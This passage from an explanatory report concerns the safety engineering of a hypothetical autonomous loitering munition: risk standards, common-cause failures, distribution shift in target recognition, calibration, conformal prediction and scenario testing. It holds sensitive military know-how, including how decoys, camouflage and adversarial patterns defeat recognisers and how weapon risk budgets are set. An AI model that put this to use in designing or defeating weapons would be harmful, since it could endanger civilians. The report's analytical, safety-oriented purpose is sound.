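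Their worked example is an invented airport where an AI system recommends when to land an aircraft that arrives unplanned. It was inspired by a real incident in December 2023, in which an overloaded air traffic controller missed a chance to land an aircraft sooner after it had declared a fuel emergency. One failure they analyse is a recommendation that the controller cannot understand in time. After a few of these, the controller may start ignoring the system or accepting its advice without understanding it. They trace this failure back to two possible causes: unusual data near the edge of the envelope, and a landing order that keeps changing as the inputs shift slightly.

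A Lapwing operator with 30 seconds to judge an unclear picture could fall into the habit of refusing everything, which wastes munitions, or of approving everything, which removes a safeguard. The method's main contribution is a list of failures specific to AI that designers can use before building anything. But Larwood and colleagues try the method only on their invented airport and don't compare it with STPA, so it is unclear whether it finds hazards that other methods miss.

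### Sorting hazards by risk

American weapons programmes rank their hazards with a standard called MIL-STD-882E. The current edition, the Department of Defense's *Standard Practice System Safety* (2023), adds one set of changes to the original text, the Department of Defense's *System Safety* (2012). Hales (2023), in *Department of Defense Joint System Safety Standards Working Group Status*, explains that the changes mainly require programmes to consider civilian harm when they list a weapon's safety requirements. The Pentagon plan behind these changes suggested features such as the ability to abort an attack after launch or adjust the warhead's power. Hales lists no change to the risk tables. DeLuca and Vega (2024), in *MIL-STD-882E*, report that a working group has found 62 gaps in the standard and may replace it in stages.

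The standard sorts possible accidents into four severity classes. "Catastrophic" covers any death, permanent total disability or a loss of at least $10 million. "Critical" covers permanent partial disability, injuries that put three or more people in hospital, or a loss of at least $1 million. "Marginal" and "negligible" cover lesser injuries and losses. An accident's severity and probability together determine its risk level.

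| Probability | Catastrophic | Critical | Marginal | Negligible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frequent | High | High | Serious | Medium |
| Probable | High | High | Serious | Medium |
| Occasional | High | Serious | Medium | Low |
| Remote | Serious | Medium | Medium | Low |
| Improbable | Medium | Medium | Medium | Low |

A hazard that could kill someone is rated at least Medium unless the designers eliminate it, and training and warnings do not count as elimination. The table also puts one death and fifty deaths in the same column, which matters for a weapon that an army launches in large numbers.

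The standard defines each probability level twice, once for a single item and once for the whole fleet. The fleet definition suits the Lapwing better, because a munition flies only once. Suppose a fatal fault occurs once in 10,000 flights. An army that flies 2,000 missions would probably never see it, which fits "remote" and makes the risk Serious. An army that flies 50,000 missions with the same weapon should expect it about five times, which fits "occasional" and makes the risk High.

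The standard ranks ways to reduce a risk, from most to least preferred: eliminating the hazard, changing the design, adding safety devices, adding warnings and training people. For the approval that lasts too long, the designers could abolish waivers, make them lapse, show operators a warning or tell them to be careful. The standard advises against relying on training and procedures alone when the harm could be catastrophic or critical.

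### More control, more checking

The standard adds a separate scale for software, based on how much control it has over dangerous hardware. The more control the software has, the more thoroughly the programme must check it. The table shows the minimum checks required when a failure could be catastrophic.

| Category | The software's control | Minimum work |
|---|---|---|
| Autonomous | It controls dangerous hardware, and nothing else can reliably step in | Analyse requirements, architecture, design and code, with in-depth safety tests |
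| Semi-autonomous | It controls dangerous hardware, but independent safeguards have time to step in | The same |
| Redundant fault tolerant | Someone or something else must complete its commands, and there are several independent safeguards | The same, without analysing the code |
| Influential | It informs an operator, who need not act to prevent an accident | Analyse requirements and architecture, with in-depth safety tests |
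| No safety impact | None | None |

These names do not match the definitions in Directive 3000.09. The directive's categories depend on who selects the target, while the categories here depend on whether anything can catch an error in time. The Lapwing's targeting software belongs in the top category because jamming can prevent anyone from intervening.

A programme that skips the work for such software must record the risk as High. Its manager must then either pay for the work or prepare a case for accepting the risk. Even if the programme does the work, reading a neural network's code does not reveal what the network will recognise.

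### Whether software has a failure probability

The standard uses this extra scale because the Department of Defense considers the failure probability of a software function "difficult at best" to determine, and rules out basing it on historical data. A thousand identical switches will wear out and fail at different times, but code does not wear out. Given the same inputs and stored values, ordinary software does the same thing every time, so it is odd to claim that a program has a 0.1% chance of failing.

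The failure rate makes more sense as a description of missions, because it depends on how and where the army uses the weapon as well as on the code. If a fault appears only when two particular signals arrive in the same millisecond, and that happens on one mission in 1,000, then one mission in 1,000 will fail. Scharre (2016), in *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk*, recounts how eight F-22 fighters lost all their onboard computers when they crossed the international date line on their first deployment to the Pacific. Flights that stayed on one side of the line could never have revealed the fault. An enemy who discovers what triggers a rare fault can likewise make it occur on every mission.

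Counting errors in the code doesn't give the failure rate either. Scharre cites estimates that ordinary software contains 15 to 50 errors per 1,000 lines, and that rigorous testing can sometimes cut this to between 0.1 and 0.5. At those lower figures, a Lapwing with 200,000 lines of code would still contain 20 to 100 errors, but the failure rate would depend on how often each one caused a failure, which might be never or every winter.

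Experts' estimates of the same risk can differ by a factor of 1,000. After the loss of the space shuttle Challenger in 1986, the physicist Richard Feynman found that NASA estimates of the chance of losing a shuttle ranged from about 1 in 100 among working engineers to 1 in 100,000 among managers. NASA lost a second shuttle, Columbia, fewer than 100 missions after Challenger, which suggests that the engineers were closer.

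In *A Risk-Based Regulatory Approach to Autonomous Weapon Systems*, Blanchard, Novelli and colleagues recommend recording how strong the evidence is for each estimate. In their example, a likelihood below 20% based on weak evidence might rank equally with one of 20% to 40% based on strong evidence. The principle is sound, but their illustrative bands are too wide for judging single missions, because they would rate a major harm with a 15% likelihood as low risk.

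### Choosing a rate and dividing it up

Suppose the army decides to tolerate at most one unintended engagement per 1,000 Lapwing missions. It cannot derive that number from engineering alone. Blanchard and colleagues would weigh the military benefit against legal and ethical principles, in a forum that also includes civilians and humanitarian organisations. Under the American standard, a designated official must accept the risk before the weapon exposes anyone to it, and a representative of the users must agree if the level is Serious or High. Both groups could usefully compare the rate with how often the weapons that the Lapwing would replace hit the wrong thing. The rate limits the design but does not excuse a commander who expects civilians in a particular box.

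The engineers then divide the total among the hazards. They might allot half of it, 1 in 2,000 missions, to civilian vehicles that the Lapwing mistakes for the truck, and keep the rest for cases such as a farm worker hidden under a tree. This share explains why the specification lets the camera mistake at most 1 civilian vehicle in 1,000 for the truck:

- The Lapwing sees about 20 civilian vehicles per mission.
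- The camera mistakes 1 in 1,000 of them for the truck.
- The receiver picks up a stray matching signal near 1 in 40 of those.
- 20 × 1/1,000 × 1/40 = 1/2,000.

The 1 in 40 is the least reliable figure, because the enemy can change it. The Lapwing's operating envelope includes simple decoy transmitters, and if the enemy put one beside every fourth farm vehicle, the failure rate would rise to 1 in 200 missions, ten times the allowance. The army would then need either a camera that makes a tenth as many mistakes or boxes with 2 civilian vehicles instead of 20. Demonstrating rates this low also takes thousands of trials.

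### One fault in a thousand weapons

At a rate of one unintended engagement per 1,000 missions, an army that flies 1,000 missions should expect one on average. If the missions are independent, the chance of having none is 0.999^1,000, or about 37%, so the chance of having at least one is about 63%.

Now suppose the army launches all 1,000 Lapwings on the same day, and they have only one fault, which the same condition triggers in every unit. That condition occurs on one day in 1,000, so each Lapwing still has a 1 in 1,000 chance of attacking the wrong thing.

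| | Independent faults | One shared condition |
|---|---|---|
| Average number of unintended engagements | 1 | 1 |
| Chance of none | 37% | 99.9% |
| Chance of at least one | 63% | 0.1% |
| Chance of six or more | About 1 in 1,700 | 1 in 1,000 |
| Number if the shared condition occurs | Does not apply | 1,000 |

In a common-cause failure, one fault or condition makes many units, or several safeguards, fail together. At the Fukushima nuclear plant in 2011, one tsunami knocked out 12 of the 13 backup generators, which stood on low ground.

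The fleet with the shared fault would have a perfect record on 999 days out of 1,000, so it would probably look safer in trials than the other fleet. But a thousand wrong strikes in one afternoon could do more than a thousand times the harm of one. The army can stop and investigate after a single wrong strike, whereas a thousand could destroy much of its own force, or widen a war, before anyone understood what was happening.

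### A different kind of risk

This possibility is central to Scharre's argument that autonomous weapons carry a qualitatively different risk from semi-autonomous ones. He judges a weapon by its damage potential, the harm it could do from when it starts to fail until a person can correct it. Damage potential depends on the warhead, the ammunition, the range, the speed of attack and the delay before correction. Scharre compares four radar-hunting weapons, two of them hypothetical, and imagines that all four have the same targeting fault.

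| Weapon | Who picks each target | What the fault could do |
|---|---|---|
| HARM, a missile that flies for about four and a half minutes | A person | One wrong strike, near where the person aimed |
| Drone that asks before each shot | A person | One wrong strike before the operator can stop it |
| Harpy, a munition that can circle for over two and a half hours | The weapon | One wrong strike, anywhere in a wide area |
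| Drone that picks its own targets | The weapon | Wrong strikes until its missiles run out |

Identical software then multiplies the damage across the fleet. Scharre considers it extremely unlikely that thousands of people would make exactly the same mistake. The autonomous fleet could therefore be more dangerous even if each weapon erred less often than a person. He adds that low failure rates can mislead officials, because a 1 in 10,000 chance of attacking a friendly unit means hundreds of attacks over millions of encounters.

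Scharre may overstate how independent people are of one another. Soldiers who receive the same false report or use the same wrong map can also make the same mistake. But some of them may notice that something is wrong and stop, whereas identical programs don't vary in this way.

The best reply is that an army can control its damage potential. A Lapwing, like a Harpy, can strike only one target, so the harm from a shared fault depends on how many munitions the army launches before somebody notices. Launching only a few caps the harm directly. Shorter missions also help, because fewer munitions are over the target area at once. If an army launches one every ten minutes, about 2 are there at any time if each stays for 20 minutes, but 15 if each stays for two and a half hours.

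Staggered release works well against lasting conditions. Suppose farmers start using a new harvester that the Lapwing's software mistakes for the radar truck. If the army launches 20 Lapwings and checks what they hit before launching more, it makes at most 20 wrong strikes instead of 1,000. This works only if someone can see the results. Staggering helps less with brief conditions, such as a day of false satellite signals. Launching the 1,000 in fifty batches on separate days would still limit the harm to 20 wrong strikes on any one day, but the chance of at least one bad day would rise from 0.1% to about 5%.

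Varied software is harder to rely on. An army could fit half its Lapwings with a network that another team trained on different pictures, but both teams might lack pictures of the same harvester. In a 1986 experiment by John Knight and Nancy Leveson, programmers separately wrote 27 versions of a program from one specification, and the versions failed on the same inputs more often than chance would predict. An army could instead put both networks in every Lapwing as a cross-check, but according to UNIDIR's *Safety, Unintentional Risk and Accidents in the Weaponization of Increasingly Autonomous Technologies* (2016), backups can cause accidents by adding hidden interactions and by encouraging people to take more risks.

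The reply is convincing for an army that uses Lapwings a few at a time. It is much less convincing for swarms, because an army that launches hundreds together to overwhelm a defence gives up small numbers and staggered release. The Lapwing's operating envelope has no limit on how many may fly at once. It needs one, such as no more than ten in the air until the crew has confirmed what the previous ten hit.

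## Why target recognition behaves differently when conditions change

The Lapwing's failure rate depends on its camera mistaking at most 1 civilian vehicle in 1,000 for the radar truck. Engineers can measure how often it makes this mistake only on the pictures they have, and the result may not hold for others. They call a difference between the data a model was trained on and the data it receives in use distribution shift.

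### From a picture to a label and a score

A camera turns a scene into a grid of numbers. A neural network multiplies and adds these numbers through many layers, and the last layer produces one raw number for each label the network can assign. The softmax formula then converts the raw numbers into scores between 0 and 1 that add up to 1. If the raw numbers are z₁ to zₙ, the score for label i is `exp(zᵢ) / (exp(z₁) + ... + exp(zₙ))`.

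| Label | Raw number | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Radar truck | 4 | 0.936 |
| Tractor | 1 | 0.047 |
| Bus | 0 | 0.017 |

The 0.936 shows only how far the radar truck's raw number is ahead of the others, and nothing in the formula makes it a 94% chance that the object is a radar truck. Training raises the scores of correct labels on pictures whose answers the developers already have, but that doesn't ensure that a score of 0.94 is right 94% of the time on new pictures. Because the scores must add up to 1, these three labels would share the whole amount even if the camera were pointing at a crane. Some detectors score each label separately, which lets a crane score low on all of them but doesn't guarantee it.

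In 2021 Major General Daniel Simpson of the US Air Force described an experimental target recogniser that worked well on images from a sensor looking for a single missile at a slant. On images from another sensor, which looked for several missiles from almost directly overhead, it was right perhaps 25% of the time but 90% confident, according to *This Air Force Targeting AI Thought It Had a 90% Success Rate*. Simpson's figures were rough, and the sensor, the angle and the number of missiles all changed at once, so his account does not show which change made the recogniser less accurate.

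### New places, seasons and angles

Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that uses AI to find objects in drone and satellite images, had similar trouble. *Point, click, destroy*, a review of Katrina Manson's 2026 book on the programme, reports that the models' success rate fell from 70% in Afghanistan to 30% in the Philippines, where people appeared against green jungle instead of dusty ground. Snow in Ukraine and Russian tanks without turrets also caused problems. In 2024 the Kyiv Independent cited Bloomberg figures that put the success rate for recognising a tank at 84% for soldiers, about 60% for Maven and 30% for Maven in snow. None of these reports explains how the testers calculated the rates, so the drops are more informative than the rates themselves.

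Weather changes both the scene and the contrast between an object and its background, as *Beyond Clear Skies* (2026) notes in a study of drone detection. In *Multiple Distribution Shift* (2025), Ngu, Taparia and colleagues isolated its effect by photographing one simulated city from the air in different weather. They trained one detector on clear pictures. On new clear pictures, it found 62% of the objects, and 75% of its detections were right. On the hardest mixture of rain, snow, fog, dust and falling leaves, it found 14% of the objects, and 16% of its detections were right. Detectors trained on pictures of one kind of bad weather did better on that mixture, but found only about a quarter of the objects.

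Recognition accuracy also depends on viewing angle. Shaya (2026), in *How Much of SAR Vehicle Recognition Is the Vehicle?*, tested networks on images of 40 civilian vehicle types from synthetic aperture radar, which builds pictures from radar echoes. Accuracy averaged 57% when the nearest angle in the training pictures was 15 degrees away, 39% at 30 degrees and 26% at 45 degrees. Spreading the same total number of pictures over more angles did not help. An optical camera would give different figures, but the Lapwing's operating envelope should still cover viewing angle, which it does not mention.

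In *Technical Risks of (Lethal) Autonomous Weapons Systems*, a white paper for the campaign group Encode Justice, Colijn and Podar point out that surroundings and uniforms can also change during a long war, though they offer no measurements.

### Recognising the background

A network may learn to recognise the ground around a vehicle instead of the vehicle. Shaya tested this by blanking out parts of the radar images in both training and testing. The images came from two sets. MSTAR, a standard benchmark since the 1990s, shows ten types of vehicle, most of them military. The other set shows the 40 civilian types.

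| What the network saw | MSTAR | Civilian vehicles, familiar scenes | Civilian vehicles, new scenes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole picture | 99.1% | 90.8% | 22.8% |
| Background only | 73.3% | 63.3% | 6.9% |
| Vehicle only | 98.5% | 87.3% | 30.8% |
| Guessing | 10% | 2.5% | 2.5% |

The network still identified the vehicle correctly in nearly three-quarters of the MSTAR pictures after the vehicle was removed. In new scenes, hiding the background raised accuracy by 8 percentage points. The Lapwing's developers could easily run the first check by blanking out the radar truck in their pictures. If a network can still identify the truck, it has probably learned to recognise the test range.

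A model may learn a misleading cue that people cannot see. In *Towards a Large Language-Vision Question Answering Model for MSTAR Automatic Target Recognition*, Ramirez, Overman and colleagues (2026) found that their model's errors centred on two armoured vehicles, the BMP-2 and BTR-70, which were the only two whose image files came from a particular conversion program. They suspect that the model learned traces of the file compression, but have not confirmed it.

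### Decoys, camouflage and adversarial patterns

An enemy, unlike the weather, can choose the conditions in which a recogniser is weakest. Decoys cause false positives by looking like a target, and camouflage causes false negatives by hiding one. In a US exercise in late 2020, soldiers and marines using algorithms and satellite pictures identified an inflatable tank, according to Republic World's *US Army’s Scarlet Dragon Experiments Revolutionize Targeting with Maven Smart System*. The inflatable apparently stood in for a real target, so finding it was a success. An enemy's inflatable might have drawn the same response, but an error rate can't be estimated from one case.

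Decoys reduce the share of detections that are real targets, even if the recogniser's accuracy on ordinary vehicles stays the same. If the enemy parks four convincing copies beside each real truck, only one detection in five is a real truck. The Lapwing's envelope therefore excludes full-size copies that also transmit.

Adversarial patterns exploit the network's arithmetic and need not resemble a target to a person. In 2014, Ian Goodfellow and colleagues altered a photograph so slightly that people could barely see the change, and the network's label went from "panda", with a score of 57.7%, to "gibbon", with 99.3%. The researchers had full control over that digital image, whereas a physical pattern must also work across distances, angles and lighting. *Fifty Years of SAR Automatic Target Recognition* (2025) lists adversarial changes and jamming among the things a radar recogniser should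 withstand. Measuring a recogniser's average performance on ordinary images cannot show whether it withstands them.

### Why most alarms can be false

Even an accurate recogniser raises mostly false alarms if real targets are rare. Suppose a camera detects 95% of radar trucks and mistakes 2% of other objects for radar trucks.

| | 1 truck in 100 objects | 1 truck in 1,000 objects |
|---|---|---|
| Objects seen | 10,000 | 100,000 |
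| Trucks among them | 100 | 100 |
| Correct alarms | 95 | 95 |
| False alarms | 198 | 1,998 |
| Share of alarms that are real | 95 / 293 = 32% | 95 / 2,093 = 4.5% |

The camera is equally good in both columns. Only the mix of objects differs.

The Lapwing's limit of 1 false alarm per 1,000 civilian vehicles is 20 times stricter, but that may still not be enough if the munition relies on the camera alone. Suppose only one box in 50 contains a truck. Over 50 missions, the munitions would encounter one truck and about 1,000 civilian vehicles. They would raise an average of 0.95 correct alarms and 1 false one, so about half the alarms would be wrong.

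The radio receiver helps a great deal. If a stray matching signal appears near only 1 in 40 of the vehicles the camera misidentifies, and the real truck is transmitting, about 97% of the targets that pass both checks are real. If snow raised the camera's false-alarm rate to 2%, that share would fall to about 66%.

A correct label can also lead to the wrong target, because detecting a vehicle does not establish who is in it. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026) describes a 2019 attack in Syria during the raid on the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi. Maven detected a vehicle that people had missed, and the ground commander called in a strike that killed two men. A survivor said they were farm labourers driving home, a claim the US military rejected.

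### Making scores mean what they say

A recogniser is calibrated if its scores match how often its labels are right. For example, labels with a score of 0.8 should be right about 80% of the time, as *Generalization Under Scrutiny* (2026) explains. Engineers check this by grouping predictions with similar scores and comparing each group's average score with the share of its predictions that were right. The average gap across groups is called the expected calibration error.

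Deep networks tend to be overconfident, and *The Paired Thermal Channel Is Two Orthogonal Axes* (2026) describes temperature scaling as a simple remedy. Engineers divide all the raw numbers by one constant, which they choose using labelled pictures kept out of training. Dividing by 2 in the earlier example lowers the truck's score from 0.936 to 0.736. The truck still comes first, so temperature scaling can reduce confidence in a wrong label but cannot correct it.

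The constant suits the pictures engineers used to choose it. In *Expectation Consistency Loss* (2026), a network that read handwritten and printed digits had a calibration error of about 1.5 percentage points on familiar collections and 16.2 on a new one. Recalibrating the network would normally take labelled pictures from the new source, which an army may not have for a new battlefield.

Calibration can fail when the mix of vehicles changes, even if every vehicle looks exactly as it did in the tests. Suppose a test set is half trucks, and 90% of the vehicles that score 0.9 for "truck" are trucks. That score is then nine times as common among trucks as among other vehicles. Where only 1 vehicle in 100 is a truck, the odds that a vehicle with that score is a truck are 9 to 99, so the score is right about 8% of the time.

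### Detecting unfamiliar inputs

Another remedy is a detector that flags pictures unlike the training data. *Distribution Shift Detection in Remote Sensing Imagery using Machine Learning Models* (Almansour and Tonguz, 2026) tested six methods that classify one aerial picture at a time. Given one familiar and one unfamiliar picture, the methods picked out the unfamiliar one 71% to 77% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. When tuned to classify 95% of one group correctly, they misclassified 83% to 88% of the other. A Lapwing relying on one of these methods would either withhold its attack for most familiar vehicles or fail to flag many unfamiliar ones.

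Methods that evaluate pictures in batches of 16, 32 or 64 generally did better, and improved with larger batches. A crew could use them to detect that a region looks different from the training data. They are less suited to a single attack, since a Lapwing encounters only about 20 civilian vehicles in a whole mission.

Detecting a shift also doesn't show how much harm the shift does. In *Diagnosing Conformal Prediction Failures Under Distribution Shift* (2026), a study of data tables from before and during the COVID-19 pandemic, detectors found a shift in every task, including those where the model's guarantees still held.

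Shaya found that gaps in the training pictures can lead a network to mistake a vehicle for another known type instead of giving a warning. In one test, the network had training pictures from the test angle for 30 vehicle types, but for another 10 it had only pictures from an angle 45 degrees away. It named those 10 correctly 9% of the time and mistook them for one of the other 30 in 90% of pictures. When no type had training pictures from the test angle, accuracy was 22%. Adding pictures from a new angle for most types can therefore make recognition worse for the types that still lack them.

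### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction replaces a single label with a list that contains the right one at a chosen rate. For a rate of 90%, a simple version works like this:

1. Collect 99 labelled pictures that played no part in training.
2. Record the score that the network gave the correct label in each.
3. Take the tenth-lowest of these scores as the cutoff.
4. For a new picture, list every label that scores at least the cutoff.

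If the new picture comes from the same source as the 99, the score of its correct label is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the combined ranking. The score misses the cutoff only if it ranks in the bottom ten, so the list contains the correct label at least 90% of the time. The Lapwing could go on to its other checks if the list contained only "radar truck", and ask the operator if it also contained "fire engine".

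*Probabilistic Object Detection with Conformal Prediction* (Ries, Kassem Sbeyti and colleagues, 2026) explains that the guarantee needs no assumptions about the network but does require the old and new pictures to be exchangeable, meaning that shuffling them together would not change the probabilities.

The guarantee is also an average over all pictures. *Scaling Full Conformal Image Classifiers* (2026) warns that it need not hold for each subgroup, so a method could do well on cars and badly on fire engines. The guarantee does not mean that 90% of the lists containing only "radar truck" are right, because the earlier problem with rare targets applies here as well.

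A separate cutoff for each class is more useful to the Lapwing's designers. With 999 pictures of civilian vehicles, they could use the lowest score for "civilian vehicle" among those pictures as that label's cutoff. The list would then omit that label for at most 1 civilian vehicle in 1,000, which is the limit in the specification. This rate is still an average over types of civilian vehicle, and it holds only if the vehicles in the box resemble those in the pictures.

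Distribution shift breaks that condition. *Pitfalls of Conformal Predictions for Medical Image Classification* (2025) found that the guarantee held on familiar images but failed when the images came from a different source or when the mix of classes changed. In the COVID-19 study, lists meant to be right 90% of the time were right anywhere from 12% to 100% of the time, depending on the task. That study used tables, so the range may not carry over to camera images.

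Recalibrating with labelled pictures from the new place can restore the guarantee, but it does not improve the recogniser. Ries and colleagues recalibrated a driving-camera detector on an unfamiliar dataset and found that conformal prediction could not fully compensate for the detector's poorer performance there. A weak recogniser produces longer lists, so the Lapwing has to query nearly everything.

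### Abstaining when unsure

All these methods need a rule for handling doubtful results. Usually the system abstains, which for the Lapwing means holding or asking. Abstaining prevents some false positives but increases false negatives.

Ngu and colleagues measured this trade-off by adding rules that discarded detections likely to be wrong, such as a pedestrian overlapping a vehicle. The results below are approximate counts per 100 real objects, converted from their percentages.

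| Detector and test | Objects found, before → after | False alarms, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Trained in clear weather, hardest test | 14 → 13 | 74 → 11 |
| Trained in snow, an easier test | 55 → 50 | 38 → 32 |

The first detector lost almost nothing by abstaining, because most of the detections it discarded were wrong. The second lost five real objects to avoid six false alarms, which is usually acceptable for a loitering munition.

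A threshold on the score does little to stop confident mistakes. The Air Force's recogniser was 90% confident but right a quarter of the time, so a threshold of 0.8 would probably have let most of its errors through. Shaya suggests a rule that does not depend on the score: compare the viewing angle with the nearest one in the training pictures for each candidate vehicle, and refer the image to an analyst if the gap is large. The Lapwing could calculate its viewing angle from its height and camera direction, and hold or ask if the gap is large.

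### Language models and newer recognisers

Language models used in targeting mainly assist analysts. In the Maven Smart System, the Pentagon's targeting platform, computer-vision models find and label objects in drone and satellite pictures. According to CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, language models answer analysts' questions, look for patterns across thousands of those detections and help develop courses of action. These functions have relied on Claude, made by Anthropic, which refused to drop its restriction on fully autonomous lethal weapons. An unnamed official credited language models with a fivefold increase in targeting speed, but that figure does not measure accuracy. If the vision model mislabels a tractor, the language model may base its analysis on the mistake.

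Vision-language models, which take both pictures and text, could do the recognising themselves. Ramirez and colleagues tuned one to 98% accuracy on MSTAR. At one stage of training, it also named vehicles that do not exist, such as "D-72" and "DMP-28". When they asked a version trained on descriptions whether a vehicle had wheels or tracks, it nearly always repeated a stock description. The 98% is weak evidence of how well the model would perform elsewhere, because Shaya's network reached 73% on the same benchmark without seeing the vehicle.

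Such models can also report things that are not there. *RSHallu* (2026) notes that they tend to do this when a question assumes something false, such as asking where the ship is in a picture that has no ship. An operator who asks "where is the radar truck?" when there is none may cause the same error. *Fine-Grained Multi Image Object Hallucination Benchmark* (2026) tested 29 models on sets of pictures. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 64.4% and GPT-5 63.1%, against an average of 36.1%. Both models date from 2025 and have stronger successors, so these scores are a poor guide to the best models now.

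*Front-to-Back* (Mots'oehli and Babeli, 2026) tested how well vision-language models match a vehicle seen from the front with the same vehicle seen from behind. The best model scored 76.6% and a simpler image-matching method scored 74%, a difference too small to show clearly that the model was better. People were much more reliable than either.

Newer designs narrow some of the gaps. When Almansour and Tonguz tested classifiers on a new collection of aerial pictures, an older network's score fell from 98% to 84%, while a newer vision transformer's fell from 99% to 91%. Better training data also helps. *Adapting Vehicle Detectors for Aerial Imagery to Unseen Domains with Weak Supervision* (Fang, Jeon and colleagues, 2025) used generative AI to make training pictures that resembled a new region. This improved vehicle detection there by 4% to 23% compared with training on the original region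 alone. General-purpose detectors meant to find any object did far worse than this method.

But size and specialised training don't guarantee good performance in new scenes. Shaya also tested a model pretrained on about 180,000 radar images. It relied on the background more than a network pretrained on ordinary photographs, and reached only 17% in new scenes.

There is little public evidence from combat to compare with these tests. Al-Monitor (2026) reported that the Pentagon and Palantir, which builds the Maven Smart System, declined to comment on how Maven had performed in the 2026 war with Iran.

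## Testing across scenarios and how much the results prove

An army has to decide whether to trust the Lapwing before using it in combat, so most of the evidence will come from tests. Testers can start by scoring how well it recognises stored pictures, but recognition gets worse when conditions change, and these scores don't measure flight, timing or responses to an enemy's tricks. Testers therefore work through several stages, each closer to real use than the one before but usually allowing fewer trials.

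### From stored pictures to a live opponent

| Stage | What the testers do with the Lapwing | What they can learn | What they may miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Component data sets | Show the camera's network thousands of labelled pictures | How often it mistakes each type of vehicle for the truck | Anything that depends on flight, timing or other parts |
| Simulation | Fly the software through millions of computer-generated missions | Rare combinations, and mistakes in the transition table | Whatever the simulator leaves out or gets wrong |
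| Hardware in the loop | Feed simulated signals to the real onboard computer | Delays and overloads | Real wind, light and vibration |
| Live range trials | Fly real munitions against planned targets on a closed range | Whether the simulator was right | Rare failures, and situations nobody planned |
| Operational tests | Let ordinary crews use it in an exercise against a team that tries to fool it | How the weapon and its crew cope with a thinking opponent | Rare failures, and tricks the opposing team didn't think of |

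The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (2025) describes similar stages and explains why no single stage is enough. Simulations can cover a huge number of circumstances only because they are simplified, while the most accurate tests are too slow and expensive to cover many.

The guidebook recommends starting with large batches of tests on single parts, such as the camera and its recognition software, to find where performance begins to fall. Live trials should concentrate there, because testers learn little from a trial that the weapon is certain to pass or fail. If the Lapwing's camera is nearly perfect at 8 km visibility and hopeless at 1 km, most of the expensive flights should take place at around 3 km. When a live result contradicts the simulation, the usual cause is a wrong assumption in the simulator, so the testers correct the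 assumption and rerun the earlier batches.

Parts that pass tests separately can still fail when used together. For example, smoke from one Lapwing's strike could hide people from the next one's camera, which tests with a single munition would not reveal. Testers can stage some dangerous cases safely by mixing real and simulated elements. A real Lapwing with a dummy warhead could fly over an empty field while a computer adds a bus to its camera picture.

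The rules for data sets are stricter than those for ordinary software. The Department of Defense's *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024), which covers operational testing of AI-enabled and autonomous systems, distinguishes four sets. Developers train the network on one set, tune it on another, and share a third with the testers. Only the testers have access to the fourth, which has no examples in common with the others and includes unfamiliar conditions and faulty inputs.

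Secrecy matters because developers can pass a known test by luck. Suppose they train 20 versions of a network, each of which gets 1 picture in 1,000 wrong. On a set of 3,000 pictures, each version has about a 5% chance of making no mistakes. If the versions err on different pictures, there is a 64% chance that at least one gets a perfect score. The manual also warns that training repeatedly on the same data can produce different networks, so a test result applies only to the network tested.

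The manual focuses on networks that, like the Lapwing's, learn from labelled examples. It excludes generative AI and reinforcement learning, in which software learns by trial and error, until test methods for them mature. A companion, the Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025), covers testing during development.

In Directive 3000.09, the Department of Defense requires testing to give enough confidence that a weapon works against "adaptive adversaries taking realistic and practicable countermeasures". Tests against a scripted target can't give that confidence, so the opposing team in a Lapwing exercise should be free to park decoys, jam the radio or keep a soldier standing beside the truck, and to change tactics after seeing what works. The results show which tactics succeed, but not how often the weapon would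 fail in a war, because a real enemy will choose its own mix of tactics.

Operational testers must also evaluate how well users can predict and interpret the system's actions, including when it leaves its operating envelope. Testers could have the crew write down what they expect before each run. If the Lapwing behaves correctly in 95 runs out of 100 but its crew predicts only 70 of the outcomes, the weapon is fairly reliable but its users cannot predict it well.

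### Choosing which scenarios to run

The Lapwing's operating envelope contains a great many situations, even though it looks narrow, because even ten factors with a few settings each can be combined in so many ways.

| Factor | Settings | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Light | High sun, low sun, overcast | 3 |
| Visibility | 3 to 5 km, 5 to 10 km, over 10 km | 3 |
| Wind | Calm, moderate, near the limit | 3 |
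| Ground | Bare soil, stubble, crops, grass | 4 |
| Truck | Transmitting, silent, under netting, moving | 4 |
| Viewing angle | Eight directions around the truck | 8 |
| Nearest other object | None, car, bus, tractor, fire engine, barn | 6 |
| People | None, beside the truck, hidden from the camera | 3 |
| Countermeasures | None, radio jamming, satellite jamming, decoy transmitter | 4 |
| Radio link | Working, intermittent, lost | 3 |

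Multiplying the last column gives 746,496 combinations. Flying each one for 20 minutes would take 28 years without a break. If the bus can arrive at any of 20 moments, the total rises to nearly 15 million. A real autonomous system can be expected to have billions to trillions of combinations, according to the Department of Defense guidebook.

Combinatorial testing reduces the number of test missions by covering every combination of settings within small groups of factors, instead of every combination across all factors. In a pairwise design, each setting of each factor appears at least once with each setting of every other factor. With three factors of two settings each, four missions can cover every pair, whereas covering every full combination takes eight.

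| Mission | Light | Ground | Radio link |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | High sun | Crops | Working |
| 2 | High sun | Stubble | Lost |
| 3 | Low sun | Crops | Lost |
| 4 | Low sun | Stubble | Working |

The tests can reveal any fault that needs only two of these settings, such as low sun and stubble, but not one that also needs a third, such as a lost link.

The ten factors in the full table form 744 pairs of settings. Covering every pair takes at least 48 missions, because each of the eight viewing angles must occur with each of the six objects. Software tools can usually get close to this minimum. Covering every group of three settings takes at least 192 missions. Richard Kuhn and colleagues at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology studied failures in several kinds of software and found that one or two factors were enough to trigger most of them, and that none needed more than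 six.

That finding is less reassuring for the Lapwing's camera, because faults in ordinary software often depend on a few conditions in the code, whereas a neural network's mistake may depend on thousands of pixels. One successful flight past a bus in low sun doesn't show that the network can handle other buses in low sun. Covering designs suit the transition table better than the camera, though they can still show gaps in a picture collection. The Department of Defense manual suggests measuring test data partly by whether it contains the combinations of features that occur in real use.

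A covering design tests rare combinations about as often as common ones, so the share of these missions that fail is not an estimate of the failure rate in service.

### Searching for failures

Another approach is to let a program look for trouble. Ritchie Lee, Mykel Kochenderfer and colleagues developed adaptive stress testing for software that keeps aircraft from colliding. Applied to the Lapwing, it would work like this:

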